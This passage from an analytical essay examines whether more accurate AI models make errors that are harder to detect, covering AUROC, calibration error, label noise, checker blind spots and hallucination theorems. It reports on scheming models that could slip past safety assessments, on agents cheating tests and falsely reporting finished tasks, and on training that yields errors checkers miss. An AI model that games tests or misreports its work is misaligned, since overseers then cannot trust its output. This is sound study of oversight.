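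Gains in percentage points are hard to compare between models because a more accurate model has less room to improve. Accepting only the more confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy by 5.0 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.4 points for GPT-5.4 nano. Nano's accuracy on all its answers was 79.6%, so it could have gained up to 20.4 points, while Sonnet could have gained up to 7.3. Sonnet got 68% of its possible improvement and nano got 22%.

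The area under the risk-coverage curve has the same limitation. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies the identification of molecules from mass spectra, points out that the area depends on both the model's error rate and the quality of the ranking, so it adjusts for the error rate when comparing confidence signals. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that when two models are equally accurate, one has the better risk-coverage curve everywhere exactly when it has the better ROC curve (detection rate against false-alarm rate) everywhere. When accuracies differ, this equivalence isn't guaranteed, and the paper prefers the risk-coverage curve. That is a sensible choice for someone buying a whole system, but the curve can't show whether the errors have become harder to find.

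The area also gives great weight to the most confident errors, because the error rate among accepted answers has a small denominator when few are accepted. If there is one error in 1,000 answers, moving it from 100th place in the ranking to first more than triples the area. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes averaging the undetected error rate over all thresholds instead. This average has a simple form,

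average undetected error rate = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

where a is accuracy. The first part comes from errors ranked above right answers. The second is there because even a perfect ranking leaves some errors in the accepted pile once the threshold is low enough.

With an AUROC of 0.85, the average rate of undetected errors across confidence thresholds is 4.4% when the model's error rate is 20% and 0.15% when it is 1%. But a model with a 1% error rate and completely uninformative confidence would average 0.5%, which is lower, and so better, than the 2% for a model that has a 20% error rate but ranks every wrong answer below every right one. The average is therefore a reasonable measure of the harm left after review but a poor measure of detection.

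Even as a measure of harm, it counts every error equally. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each question its own penalty L for a wrong answer, which they estimate by having language models judge which mistakes would be worst. A right answer earns 1 point and an unnecessary refusal loses 2, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L). That is 73% for a penalty of 10 and 97% for a penalty of 100. Among 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered the largest number of answerable questions but came 14th on the paper's overall measure. Half the questions in the benchmark call for a refusal, and Sol refused only 62% of those, so its low place reflects its answering when it should decline more than how well it ranks its answers.

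The right measure depends on the question. To test whether a signal separates wrong answers from right ones, researchers should use AUROC or the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Someone planning a reviewer's workload needs flag precision and the number of flags. For people who will rely on the answers, the undetected error rate matters most, with more harmful errors given more weight.

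AUROC also has a weakness when errors are rare, because it averages over false-alarm rates too high to be practical. The checker in the table has an AUROC of 0.85. A second checker that flagged 70% of wrong answers and no correct ones would have the same AUROC, but its flag precision would be 100% at any error rate. At a 1% error rate, most reviewers would much prefer the second checker.

A coarse confidence scale can also lower AUROC. Cacioli's scale had four levels, and among the 14 models that passed his screen for usable confidence, AUROC tended to be lower for those that kept more of their answers (a rank correlation of −0.80). He attributes this to the scale. A model that keeps nearly all its answers produces many ties in confidence, and ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. Keeping nearly all answers is reasonable when a model is accurate, so a test like this could make an accurate model's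 errors look harder to detect than a finer scale would.

### Calibration error can fall because accuracy rose

A more basic problem with expected calibration error (ECE) is that it can improve even when a model's confidence gets no better at identifying errors. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 98%. If it is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0.28. If a later version still gives every answer 98% but is right 95% of the time, its ECE is 0.03. Both versions give right and wrong answers the same confidence, so confidence can't be used to tell them apart.

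*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If a model states the same confidence q for every answer and q is above its accuracy a, its ECE is q − a, which falls by one point for each point of accuracy gained. *JUCAL* (2026) connects the problem to the fact that ECE, unlike the Brier score, isn't a proper scoring rule.

Real models show the pattern too. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. They then tried to remove the effect of accuracy. One method keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another gives more weight to the better model's errors until its weighted accuracy matches the weaker model's. Controls like these often changed which model looked better calibrated, with reversals in up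 to 53% of comparisons between small and large models, depending on the method.

These reversals are good evidence that comparing models by raw ECE is unsafe, but they don't show that the original winner was worse. Take model B from the previous section, which is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. If we reweight its answers to an accuracy of 70%, its ECE rises from zero to 0.25, which is worse than that of a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. The adjustment penalises the better model even though its confidence was correct. AUROC avoids this problem, because giving all wrong answers more weight doesn't change how often a right answer outranks a wrong one.

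### Mistakes in the answer key

All of these measures depend on knowing which answers are wrong, and answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose 2% of the keys in a test are wrong, and a confidence signal has a true AUROC of 0.90. If a model is wrong 30% of the time, the test marks about 308 of every 1,000 answers as wrong, 294 of which are actually wrong. The measured AUROC is 0.88, close to the true value.

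If a model is wrong only 2% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 20 errors, and faulty answer keys mark about 20 right answers as wrong. The signal correctly gives these right answers high confidence, but the test counts that as a mistake, which lowers the measured AUROC to 0.70.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this effect, which simplifies to

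measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(u + v − 1).

Here u is the share of answers marked right that are right, and v is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. In the second example, u is almost 1 and v is 0.5, so the signal keeps only half its advantage over chance.

The formula assumes that, given whether an answer is really right, mistakes in the key are unrelated to confidence. If so, label errors shrink the results for every signal on a given model by the same factor, and the best signal should still rank first. Comparisons between models are less reliable. If the error rate fell from 30% to 2% across a series of models, a researcher would see AUROC drop from 0.88 to 0.70 and might conclude that errors had become much harder to detect, even though the signal had not changed.

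*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, in which this danger isn't visible because the model's error rate is left out. If each label is wrong with probability p, the measured AUROC is the true one times (1 − 2p), plus p. The formula works when half the answers are wrong, because label errors then contaminate the groups of right and wrong answers equally. For a model with a 2% error rate and 2% label errors, it would predict a measured AUROC of 0.88 instead of 0.70.

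Someone who knows how contaminated each group is can estimate the true figure from the measured one. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) does this for labels that data owners had deliberately scrambled for privacy. In the example above, the correction would double the signal's measured advantage over chance, turning 0.70 back into 0.90, but it would also double any sampling error.

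*MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, cites an earlier survey that found an average of 3.3% wrong keys across ten major benchmarks, so a 2% rate is not pessimistic. Mistakes are also more common among the questions that strong models appear to fail. The *MMGist* researchers gave 23,250 questions to 12 models. All 12 models failed the same 695, and manual checks found that 27.8% of those were defective. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses patterns in many models' answers to find suspicious questions. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

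Physics benchmarks are the most extreme case. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 failures were caused by problems with the question, the reference answer or the automatic grader, and only four were the model's errors. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same value. If the same share of all apparent errors in a test were false, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.51. The share may have been lower across all apparent errors, because the physicists examined only questions the model seemed to fail every time.

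Label errors can also distort comparisons between confidence signals when the errors are related to confidence. Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence signals, scoring the same answers with seven automatic methods. Many of these methods measured word overlap with a short reference answer, so they tended to mark long answers wrong. Some confidence signals also fall as answers get longer. As a result, answer length alone did about as well as more sophisticated signals under the word-overlap scores. Length came last when the answers were scored by another language model, which agreed better with human judges.

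Random mistakes in the key can only pull a useful signal's AUROC towards 0.5 on average, but a bias shared by the scorer and the signal can raise it. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much a signal's ranking can depend on the scoring method. The lowest token probability in the answer was among the three best signals on 12.5% of the datasets when they averaged over several language-model judges, and on 50% when they picked the scoring method that favoured it most.

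### A correlation that better scoring weakened

A study of four small models shows how such a bias can create a link between accuracy and detectability. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) put 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset to two Llama-3 models, a Mistral model and a Gemma-2 model, each at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers. He used the average log probability of the tokens in each answer as its confidence. He then measured how informative that confidence was by the share of uncertainty it removed under the log score, the same quantity as in the table above.

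Earlier versions of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was on the trivia questions, the less informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Mistral was the least accurate model and had the most informative confidence, while Gemma-2 was the most accurate and had the least informative. If this result had held up, it would have been direct evidence that more accurate models make errors that are harder to detect.

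The automatic scorer often rejected full sentences that contained the right answer, because it accepted only answers that matched a known answer exactly or had very similar spelling. A check against 1,200 human judgements showed that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed the scorer to accept any answer that contained a known correct one. Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and the share of uncertainty its confidence removed fell from 33% to 21%, moving it from first place to third. The rank correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.80 on the trivia questions and to zero on Natural Questions.

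Mistral's AUROC also fell, from 0.855 to 0.792, when the labels improved. If the scoring errors had been random, removing them should have raised the AUROC of a useful signal. So the old scorer must have tended to mark correct answers wrong when Mistral's confidence in them was lower, which made that confidence look better at detecting errors than it was.

The remaining correlation of −0.80 is weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, four give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. The corrected scorer also still mislabels some answers. In a further check of seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were right, and this share varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. Gemma-2's confidence was the least informative of the four by AUROC on the trivia questions, but the study no longer supports a general inverse link,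 and Cacioli has withdrawn the claim.

The models with more informative confidence on the trivia questions gained more accuracy when they answered only the half they were most confident about. This result grew stronger with better scoring, and the two rankings now matched exactly. The comparison still partly reflects accuracy, because a less accurate model has more to gain. The base version of Llama-3 gained 26.3 points and the version trained to follow instructions gained 24.4, but the base version achieved only 55% of its possible improvement, compared with 59% for the other.

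Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing tasks with exact answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses program-generated problems, such as matrix multiplications, so the whole correct output is known in advance and each entry is either right or wrong. The paper also distinguishes two ways of computing AUROC. Comparing entries across all outputs can give a high score to a signal that only separates easy problems from hard ones. Comparing entries within one output tests whether the signal can locate the mistake, which is what a reviewer with a single long document needs.

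Exact tasks of this kind cover only a small part of what people ask models to do. For open questions, Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest computing AUROC separately with several language-model judges and averaging the results. The standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04 with one judge, and averaging over four roughly halved it, but averaging won't remove a bias that all the judges share.

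### How many errors a test needs

Even with perfect labels, a test of an accurate model may contain too few errors to measure error detection. To compute AUROC, a researcher can take each error, find the share of right answers with higher confidence than the error, and average these shares. When right answers are plentiful, the precision of the result depends almost entirely on the number of errors.

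At an AUROC of 0.8, a common approximation puts the standard deviation of these shares at about 0.27. Dividing this by the square root of the number of errors gives the standard error of the AUROC estimate. A model with a 1% error rate makes about 100 errors in 10,000 graded answers, so the standard error is about 0.03. With 1,000 graded answers, it makes about ten errors and the standard error is about 0.08, so an estimate of 0.80 could come from a mediocre signal or an excellent one.

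Comparing two models takes more errors still. To make a difference between 0.80 and 0.75 equal to two standard errors, a test needs about 240 errors from each model. That means 1,200 graded answers per model at a 20% error rate and 24,000 at 1%. The detection rate has the same problem, with a standard error of 13 percentage points if the true rate is 80% and there are ten errors. The false-alarm rate, which depends on the plentiful right answers, is easy to measure precisely. (Showing that undetected errors are extremely rare is a separate and harder task.)

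Lane describes bootstrapping as a way to estimate this uncertainty. A researcher draws many new samples from the graded answers, with replacement, and sees how much the measure varies between them. This can show that a small test gives an imprecise estimate, but it only reuses the errors already in the test. If all ten errors come from one topic, bootstrapping can't show how well the signal detects errors on another.

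Several published comparisons are near these limits. In the 20-model study, Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.72 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was slightly more accurate, had 0.62. With 524 questions, those figures are based on about 38 and 33 errors. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference is less than one and a half standard errors, too little to conclude that the more accurate model's errors are harder to detect. Cacioli suggests that his screen may need 1,000 or more questions for a model with accuracy above 95%. Even 1,000 questions would produce at most about 50 errors, and the standard error at an AUROC of 0.8 would still be about 0.04.

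## The argument that accuracy and detectability can come apart

The comparisons in the previous section are too small and too noisy to show whether better models make errors that are harder to find. Theory can't settle that question, but it can show what would have to happen for models to become more accurate without their errors becoming easier to detect. Signal detection theory, a well-established theory that psychologists use to study how people tell two things apart, predicts that accuracy and detectability improve together, because an observer with better evidence gives more accurate answers and also has a better idea of which ones to doubt.

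### Why better evidence should make errors easier to find

Suppose a model has to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative, and there are equally many of each. In the standard version of the theory, each review yields a single number, x, that sums up the evidence. For positive reviews x follows a bell curve centred on d′/2, and for negative ones it follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, d′ ("d-prime"), therefore measures the strength of the evidence. An ideal observer answers "positive" when x is above zero and "negative" otherwise, and is right with probability

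a = Φ(d′/2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular answer is right:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′|x|)).

This confidence is 50% when x is zero and grows as x moves away from zero in either direction. The observer makes a mistake only when x falls on the wrong side of zero. With strong evidence that rarely happens, and when it does, x usually lands just past zero, where confidence is low. Correct answers mostly come from values of x far from zero. The AUROC of the observer's confidence is

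AUROC = [1 / (a(1 − a))] × ∫ φ(t + d′/2) Φ(d′/2 − t) dt,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and t runs from zero to infinity. The integral goes through every strength t that the evidence behind a wrong answer can have, and adds up the chance that a right answer has stronger evidence.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate | Undetected error rate |
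|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 39% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 66% | 2.2% |

On this account, a more accurate model makes fewer errors, and a reviewer who reads its least confident answers finds a larger share of the errors that remain.

Servajean and Servajean tested how close language models come to the ideal. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether somebody had deleted a "the". The models also rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings to calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. Dividing meta-d′ by the real d′ gives the share of the available evidence reflected in the confidence ratings. This share ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

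The rank correlation between d′ and AUROC was 0.9. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, and its AUROC was also higher. Efficiency would have to fall a lot to cancel out such an advantage in d′. Suppose a model's confidence used 90% of the evidence and its d′ rose from 2 to 3. Its AUROC would drop only if that share fell below 60%, which is lower than any in the study.

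This is good support for the optimistic view on yes-or-no tasks. But d′ varied most between tasks, so the correlation mainly shows that a model's confidence is more informative on tasks that are easy for it. This doesn't show that the remaining errors are easier to find when a better model replaces a worse one on the same task.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The theory assumes that confidence draws on the same evidence as the answer. A person who reads only the model's text never sees x. If she relies on her own knowledge of the subject, and her chance of noticing an error doesn't depend on how strong the model's evidence was, her detection rate will stay the same however accurate the model becomes. (The assumption can also fail in the helpful direction, when a checker gathers more evidence after the model has answered.)

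It also assumes that improvement means stronger evidence about every item. Suppose that of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 concern popular misconceptions. The false answers to these are so common in the training text that the model always gives them, with the same range of confidence as its right answers. On the other 900 questions the model behaves like an ideal observer, and each new version has a higher d′.

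| d′ on the other 900 questions | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Misconceptions as a share of errors | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 26% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 76% | 41% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 84% | 62% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 88% | 83% | 0.58 |

AUROC rises at first because the errors due to weak evidence become easier to recognise. It then falls because those errors are disappearing while the confident errors remain. On the 900 questions, the model's confidence still becomes better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC climbing from 0.66 to 0.96.

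### When the plain errors go first

The same thing can happen with any checker, whether it is a program, a second model or a person. Suppose the checker catches 95% of a model's plain errors, such as code that crashes, but only 30% of its subtle ones, such as the directory test that CriticGPT noticed. The older model makes plain errors in 15% of its answers and subtle errors in another 5%. A newer model makes 90% fewer plain errors and 40% fewer subtle ones.

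| | Plain errors | Subtle errors | Error rate | Detection rate | Undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 15% | 5% | 20% | 79% | 4.25% |
| Newer model | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 52% | 2.2% |

The checker's detection rate has fallen from 79% to 52%, even though it is as good as before at catching each kind of error. This is because subtle errors have grown from a quarter of the total to two-thirds, not because errors are rarer. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the AUROC of its flags drops from 0.84 to 0.71.

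The detection rate falls whenever plain errors shrink by a larger factor than subtle ones, and rises when subtle errors shrink by the larger factor. If the newer model had kept 9 points of plain error and only half a point of subtle error, the checker would have caught 92% of its errors.

Plain errors may disappear before subtle ones because developers have to notice an error before they can fix it. But some improvements don't depend on anyone noticing errors. Most readers would miss a false date in a fluent biography, yet a model that has learned more dates will make fewer such errors even if no reader ever spotted one. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger, including those that compare models of different sizes.

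### Fewer errors can't by themselves let more through

However far the detection rate falls, the newer model in this example still leaves about half as many undetected errors as the older one. That isn't an accident of the numbers. Take a fixed set of N questions, and for each wrong answer i let mᵢ be the chance that the checker misses it. The undetected error rate is

u = (1/N) × (sum of mᵢ over all the wrong answers).

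Now suppose some wrong answers become right and the rest stay as they were, while the checker and its threshold don't change. The sum loses the terms for the corrected answers and gains none. Every term is zero or more, so u either falls or stays the same. It stays the same only if the checker would have caught all the corrected errors.

A second, cruder bound is that u can never exceed the error rate, because undetected errors are a subset of errors. The newer model's error rate is 4.5% and the older model's undetected error rate was 4.25%, so the detection rate would have to fall from 79% to below 6% for more errors to go undetected than with the older model. A model with an error rate under 4.25% would have fewer undetected errors than the older model even if nobody checked its output.

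For u to rise, the newer model must make subtle errors that the older one didn't, plain errors must become subtle, or the checking must become less strict. The second change can raise u a lot. Suppose that 10 of the older model's 15 percentage points of plain error disappear and the other 5 become subtle. The error rate halves to 10%, all of it subtle, but the undetected error rate rises from 4.25% to 7%.

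The proof also assumes that the questions stay the same, but people give better models harder work, which brings new errors. The threshold for reviewing an answer can change too. A reviewer who always reads the most suspicious tenth of the answers may miss an error she used to catch if the newly corrected answers look more suspicious than the wrong one.

### Selecting and training against a checker

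Developers also use checkers to decide which answers to release and which to reward, which can leave errors that the checker is less able to catch. Suppose a developer runs the checker from the example over 10,000 answers from the older model and discards everything it flags. With a 10% false-alarm rate, 7,200 right answers remain, along with 75 plain errors and 350 subtle ones. The error rate drops from 20% to 5.6%. But if a second checker with the same abilities independently checks the remaining answers, it will catch only 41% of the errors, compared with 79% before. If the first checker applies a fixed rule, running it again will catch none of them, because it has already passed them all.

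Adding more checkers helps only with errors that some of them can see. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, separates out the share c of errors that lie in a blind spot common to all the checkers of one kind. If each of k checkers independently catches any other error with probability d, and somebody corrects every error they catch without adding new ones, the error rate falls from e to

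e × [c + (1 − c)(1 − d)^k].

If the error rate is 20%, a tenth of the errors fall in a blind spot that all checkers share, and each checker catches 70% of the other errors that reach it, then one checker lowers the error rate to 7.4% and three lower it to 2.5%. Adding more checkers can't lower it below 2%. The first checker catches 63% of all the errors that reach it, but a fourth would catch only 14%. Gutiérrez notes that doing better requires a different source of evidence, such as a formal proof or a human expert.

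Unlike discarding answers, training changes what the model produces next, so it can replace plain errors with subtle ones. This is most likely on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose that out of 10,000 attempts it gets 100 right, 1,000 subtly wrong and 8,900 plainly wrong. The same checker passes 90 of the right answers, 700 of the subtle errors and 445 of the plain ones. If the developer trains the model to imitate the answers that passed, and its new answers have the same mix as those, 7% will be right, 57% subtly wrong and 36% plainly wrong.

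Accuracy has risen from 1% to 7%, but the detection rate has fallen from 88% to 55% and the undetected error rate has risen from 11% to 41%. A better checker, or easier problems on which right answers are common, would give training more right answers to reinforce. So the example shows that such training can increase undetected errors while improving accuracy, not that it usually does.

Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" create a similar pressure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this grading, a guess always scores at least as high as an admission of ignorance. When a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance, users lose one of the clearest warnings it can give that its answer may be wrong.

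The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reports an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro answered 4,326 short factual questions. Its scores imply that it got 71% right and 28% wrong. In a second condition, the model produced two independent answers to each question and withheld its answer if it judged them inconsistent. Wrong answers fell to 9%, and right answers fell to 61%. Anyone choosing between the two systems by accuracy would pick the first, which gave about three times as many wrong answers without warning.

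### The case of automated alignment research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps researchers work out whether the next is safe to deploy. The plan produces a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

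The argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge with systematic errors. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. If training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, the errors that remain will be ones the judges don't notice.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They may rely on arguments that people can't follow, and they may produce more work than anyone can read carefully.

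Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes. If ten independent studies would each miss a scheming model half the time, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that they all rest on the same false assumption and miss it for that reason, the chance is about one in ten. A reader who found no fault with any study's methods could still assume the studies were independent and underestimate the chance that all ten missed the model by a factor of about a hundred.

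This argument is about what training is likely to do, and the paper doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss in AI research compared with human research. It does cite evidence that agents misbehave on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These error rates are high, but they don't measure how hard the errors are to detect, and the paper acknowledges that many such errors are currently easy to catch.

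Human researchers also write to please reviewers, and whole fields have been wrong together. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. So the claim must be that agents are under more pressure of this kind than people are. That is plausible when training optimises directly for approval, but the difference is one of degree. Unfamiliar mistakes could be harder to catch, but they could also be easier, since an error that no person would make may be obvious to anyone who sees it.

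A more basic difficulty with the argument is that undetected errors can become a larger share of all errors without becoming more common. If training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others alone, the undetected error rate doesn't rise. For it to rise, training has to produce new errors that pass review, or the tasks have to become harder to judge. Bowkis and colleagues expect the second. The number of undetected errors can also grow while their rate falls. If agents produce ten times as many results with half the undetected error rate, five times as many undetected errors will enter the literature, and a safety assessment may depend on any one of them.

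In science, later experiments usually expose earlier mistakes, so most fields make progress even though individual judgements are poor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not get that chance, because the experiment that exposes an overoptimistic assessment could be the deployment of a dangerous system. This seems to me the strongest part of their case, though it applies less to today's models, whose failures developers can usually observe and survive. They also accept that breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones might help, but consider it an open question whether the smaller ones really are easier.

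### What the theorems about hallucination prove

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also contains a theorem that seems to tie accuracy directly to error detection. The theorem applies to base models, which have had no post-training, and relates the errors a model makes when writing to the errors it would make when judging what is true.

Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The test, called Is-It-Valid, draws half its statements from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half at random from E, with every error equally likely. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

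error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. Each false statement above the threshold adds at least 1/|E| to the model's error rate but only 1/(2|E|) to the test's. The other misjudged statements are valid ones below the threshold. If δ is small, the model assigns statements below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in the training text. The valid statements among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, so the rest must be on false statements.

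The theorem explains why a model makes mistakes about facts that follow no pattern. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and a model can't infer a date that the training text doesn't contain. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

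The inequality implies that a model with a low error rate and a small δ must be good at telling valid statements from wrong ones in the test. It doesn't follow that a more accurate model is better at recognising its own mistakes, because the wrong statements in the test are chosen at random, while a model's own mistakes are the wrong statements to which it assigns the highest probability.

Suppose two models each have to give the birthdays of 1,000 people, and each knows 980 of them for certain. For the other 20 people, the first model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, while the second gives 99% to one wrong date and 1% to the right one. Both have an error rate of about 2%, and δ is zero for both at the threshold of 1/364, or about 0.27%.

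The first model gives every date for the 20 unknown people a probability just under the threshold, so the judge flags all of its mistakes. The second model gives its mistakes a probability of 99%, so the judge passes all of them. Yet the second model does better than the first on the Is-It-Valid test. It rejects more than 99.99% of randomly chosen wrong dates and accepts the 20 people's true birthdays, which the first model rejects.

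So the theorem allows two models with almost the same error rate to have detection rates of 100% and zero. A small δ doesn't rule this out, because δ compares probabilities at only one threshold, and the second model has a small δ despite being badly overconfident. Kalai and colleagues use the theorem to explain where errors come from, and none of this is a flaw in it, but it isn't evidence for or against accurate models being able to find their own errors. Gutiérrez makes a related point about claims that checking is easier than generating. Some false claims break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, while others take as much expertise to refute as the right answer would take to produce.

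Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem, about detection itself, in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They ask whether detection is inherently difficult or will become easier as models improve. In their setting, a detector receives an endless list of true statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it is always right about whether the model ever produces a falsehood. They prove that this is as hard as identifying a language from examples alone when it could be any of many possible languages, which is impossible for most collections of languages. True statements alone don't show whether a new statement is false or just hasn't appeared yet.

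If the list also includes false statements, labelled as false, detection is always possible. The detector reports that the model produces no falsehoods until it finds a labelled one that the model would produce. This is a strong argument for giving checkers examples of errors. But the result treats a model with one falsehood the same as a model with a million, and it sets no limit on how long detection takes, so it does not show whether detection becomes easier as models improve. It does suggest that detection could become harder in practice, because the most useful examples for training a checker are the model's own mistakes, and an accurate model supplies few of them, especially of the kind that graders also overlook.

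## Whether larger and newer models know better when they are wrong

As a model improves, its confidence could become a better or worse guide to its errors. Researchers were testing this before chat assistants existed, and the early results were mixed.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues compared an image classifier from the 1990s with a much deeper, newer one. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. This finding is about calibration, so it doesn't show that a better model's confidence is less useful for identifying its mistakes. Guo and colleagues removed most of the overconfidence by dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, which does little to change which answers rank highest.

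Early results on language models were more encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used the true-or-false method described earlier and found that larger models judged their own answers better. Plaut and colleagues (2024) found that more accurate chat models also had higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but were no better calibrated.

Later work has mostly found smaller and less regular gains. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) cites four papers in which larger models were better calibrated. In its own tests of how well confidence holds up when the language of a prompt or answer varies, larger models did mildly better on average, but the trend was often inconsistent across models and confidence signals.

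### Sizes within one family

Comparing models from the same family is the cleanest way to test the effect of size, because they usually share much of their training. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal weights that training adjusts, so a 4B model has four billion parameters.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested two pairs of this kind on seven tasks. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they measured the model's confidence by dividing the probability of its chosen answer by the total probability of all the options. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

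| AUROC by task | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 0.817 | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.803 | 0.847 | 0.756 | 0.820 |
| News topics | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.718 | 0.683 |
| Choosing a likely continuation | 0.809 | 0.857 | 0.698 | 0.804 |
| School mathematics | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trivia | 0.829 | 0.859 | 0.775 | 0.814 |
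| Trivia with a source text | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| **Mean AUROC** | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.749 | 0.786 |
| **Mean accuracy** | 78% | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| **Mean ECE** | 0.163 | 0.116 | 0.256 | 0.159 |

From Qwen3 4B to 30B, accuracy rose by seven points and calibration error fell by more than a quarter, but AUROC hardly changed, rising on four tasks and falling on three. Anyone who saw only the accuracy and calibration error would think that the larger model was much better at recognising its errors.

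The Gemma figures fit the earlier point that ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. From 4B to 12B, accuracy rose by 9.7 points and ECE fell by the same amount. But AUROC also rose, from 0.749 to 0.786, with gains on five of the seven tasks.

In both families, the larger model had a lower AUROC on the yes-or-no reading questions and on news topics. The larger models gained little accuracy on these tasks, and the larger Qwen model was slightly less accurate on news topics. This fits signal detection theory, in which better confidence comes from stronger evidence. But Qwen's AUROC also fell on trivia with a source text, where its accuracy rose by ten points.

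Even if AUROC stays flat, users are better off when the error rate falls. The error rate fell from 22% for the smaller Qwen model to 15% for the larger one, so a checker that catches the same share of errors from both will miss about a third fewer from the larger model.

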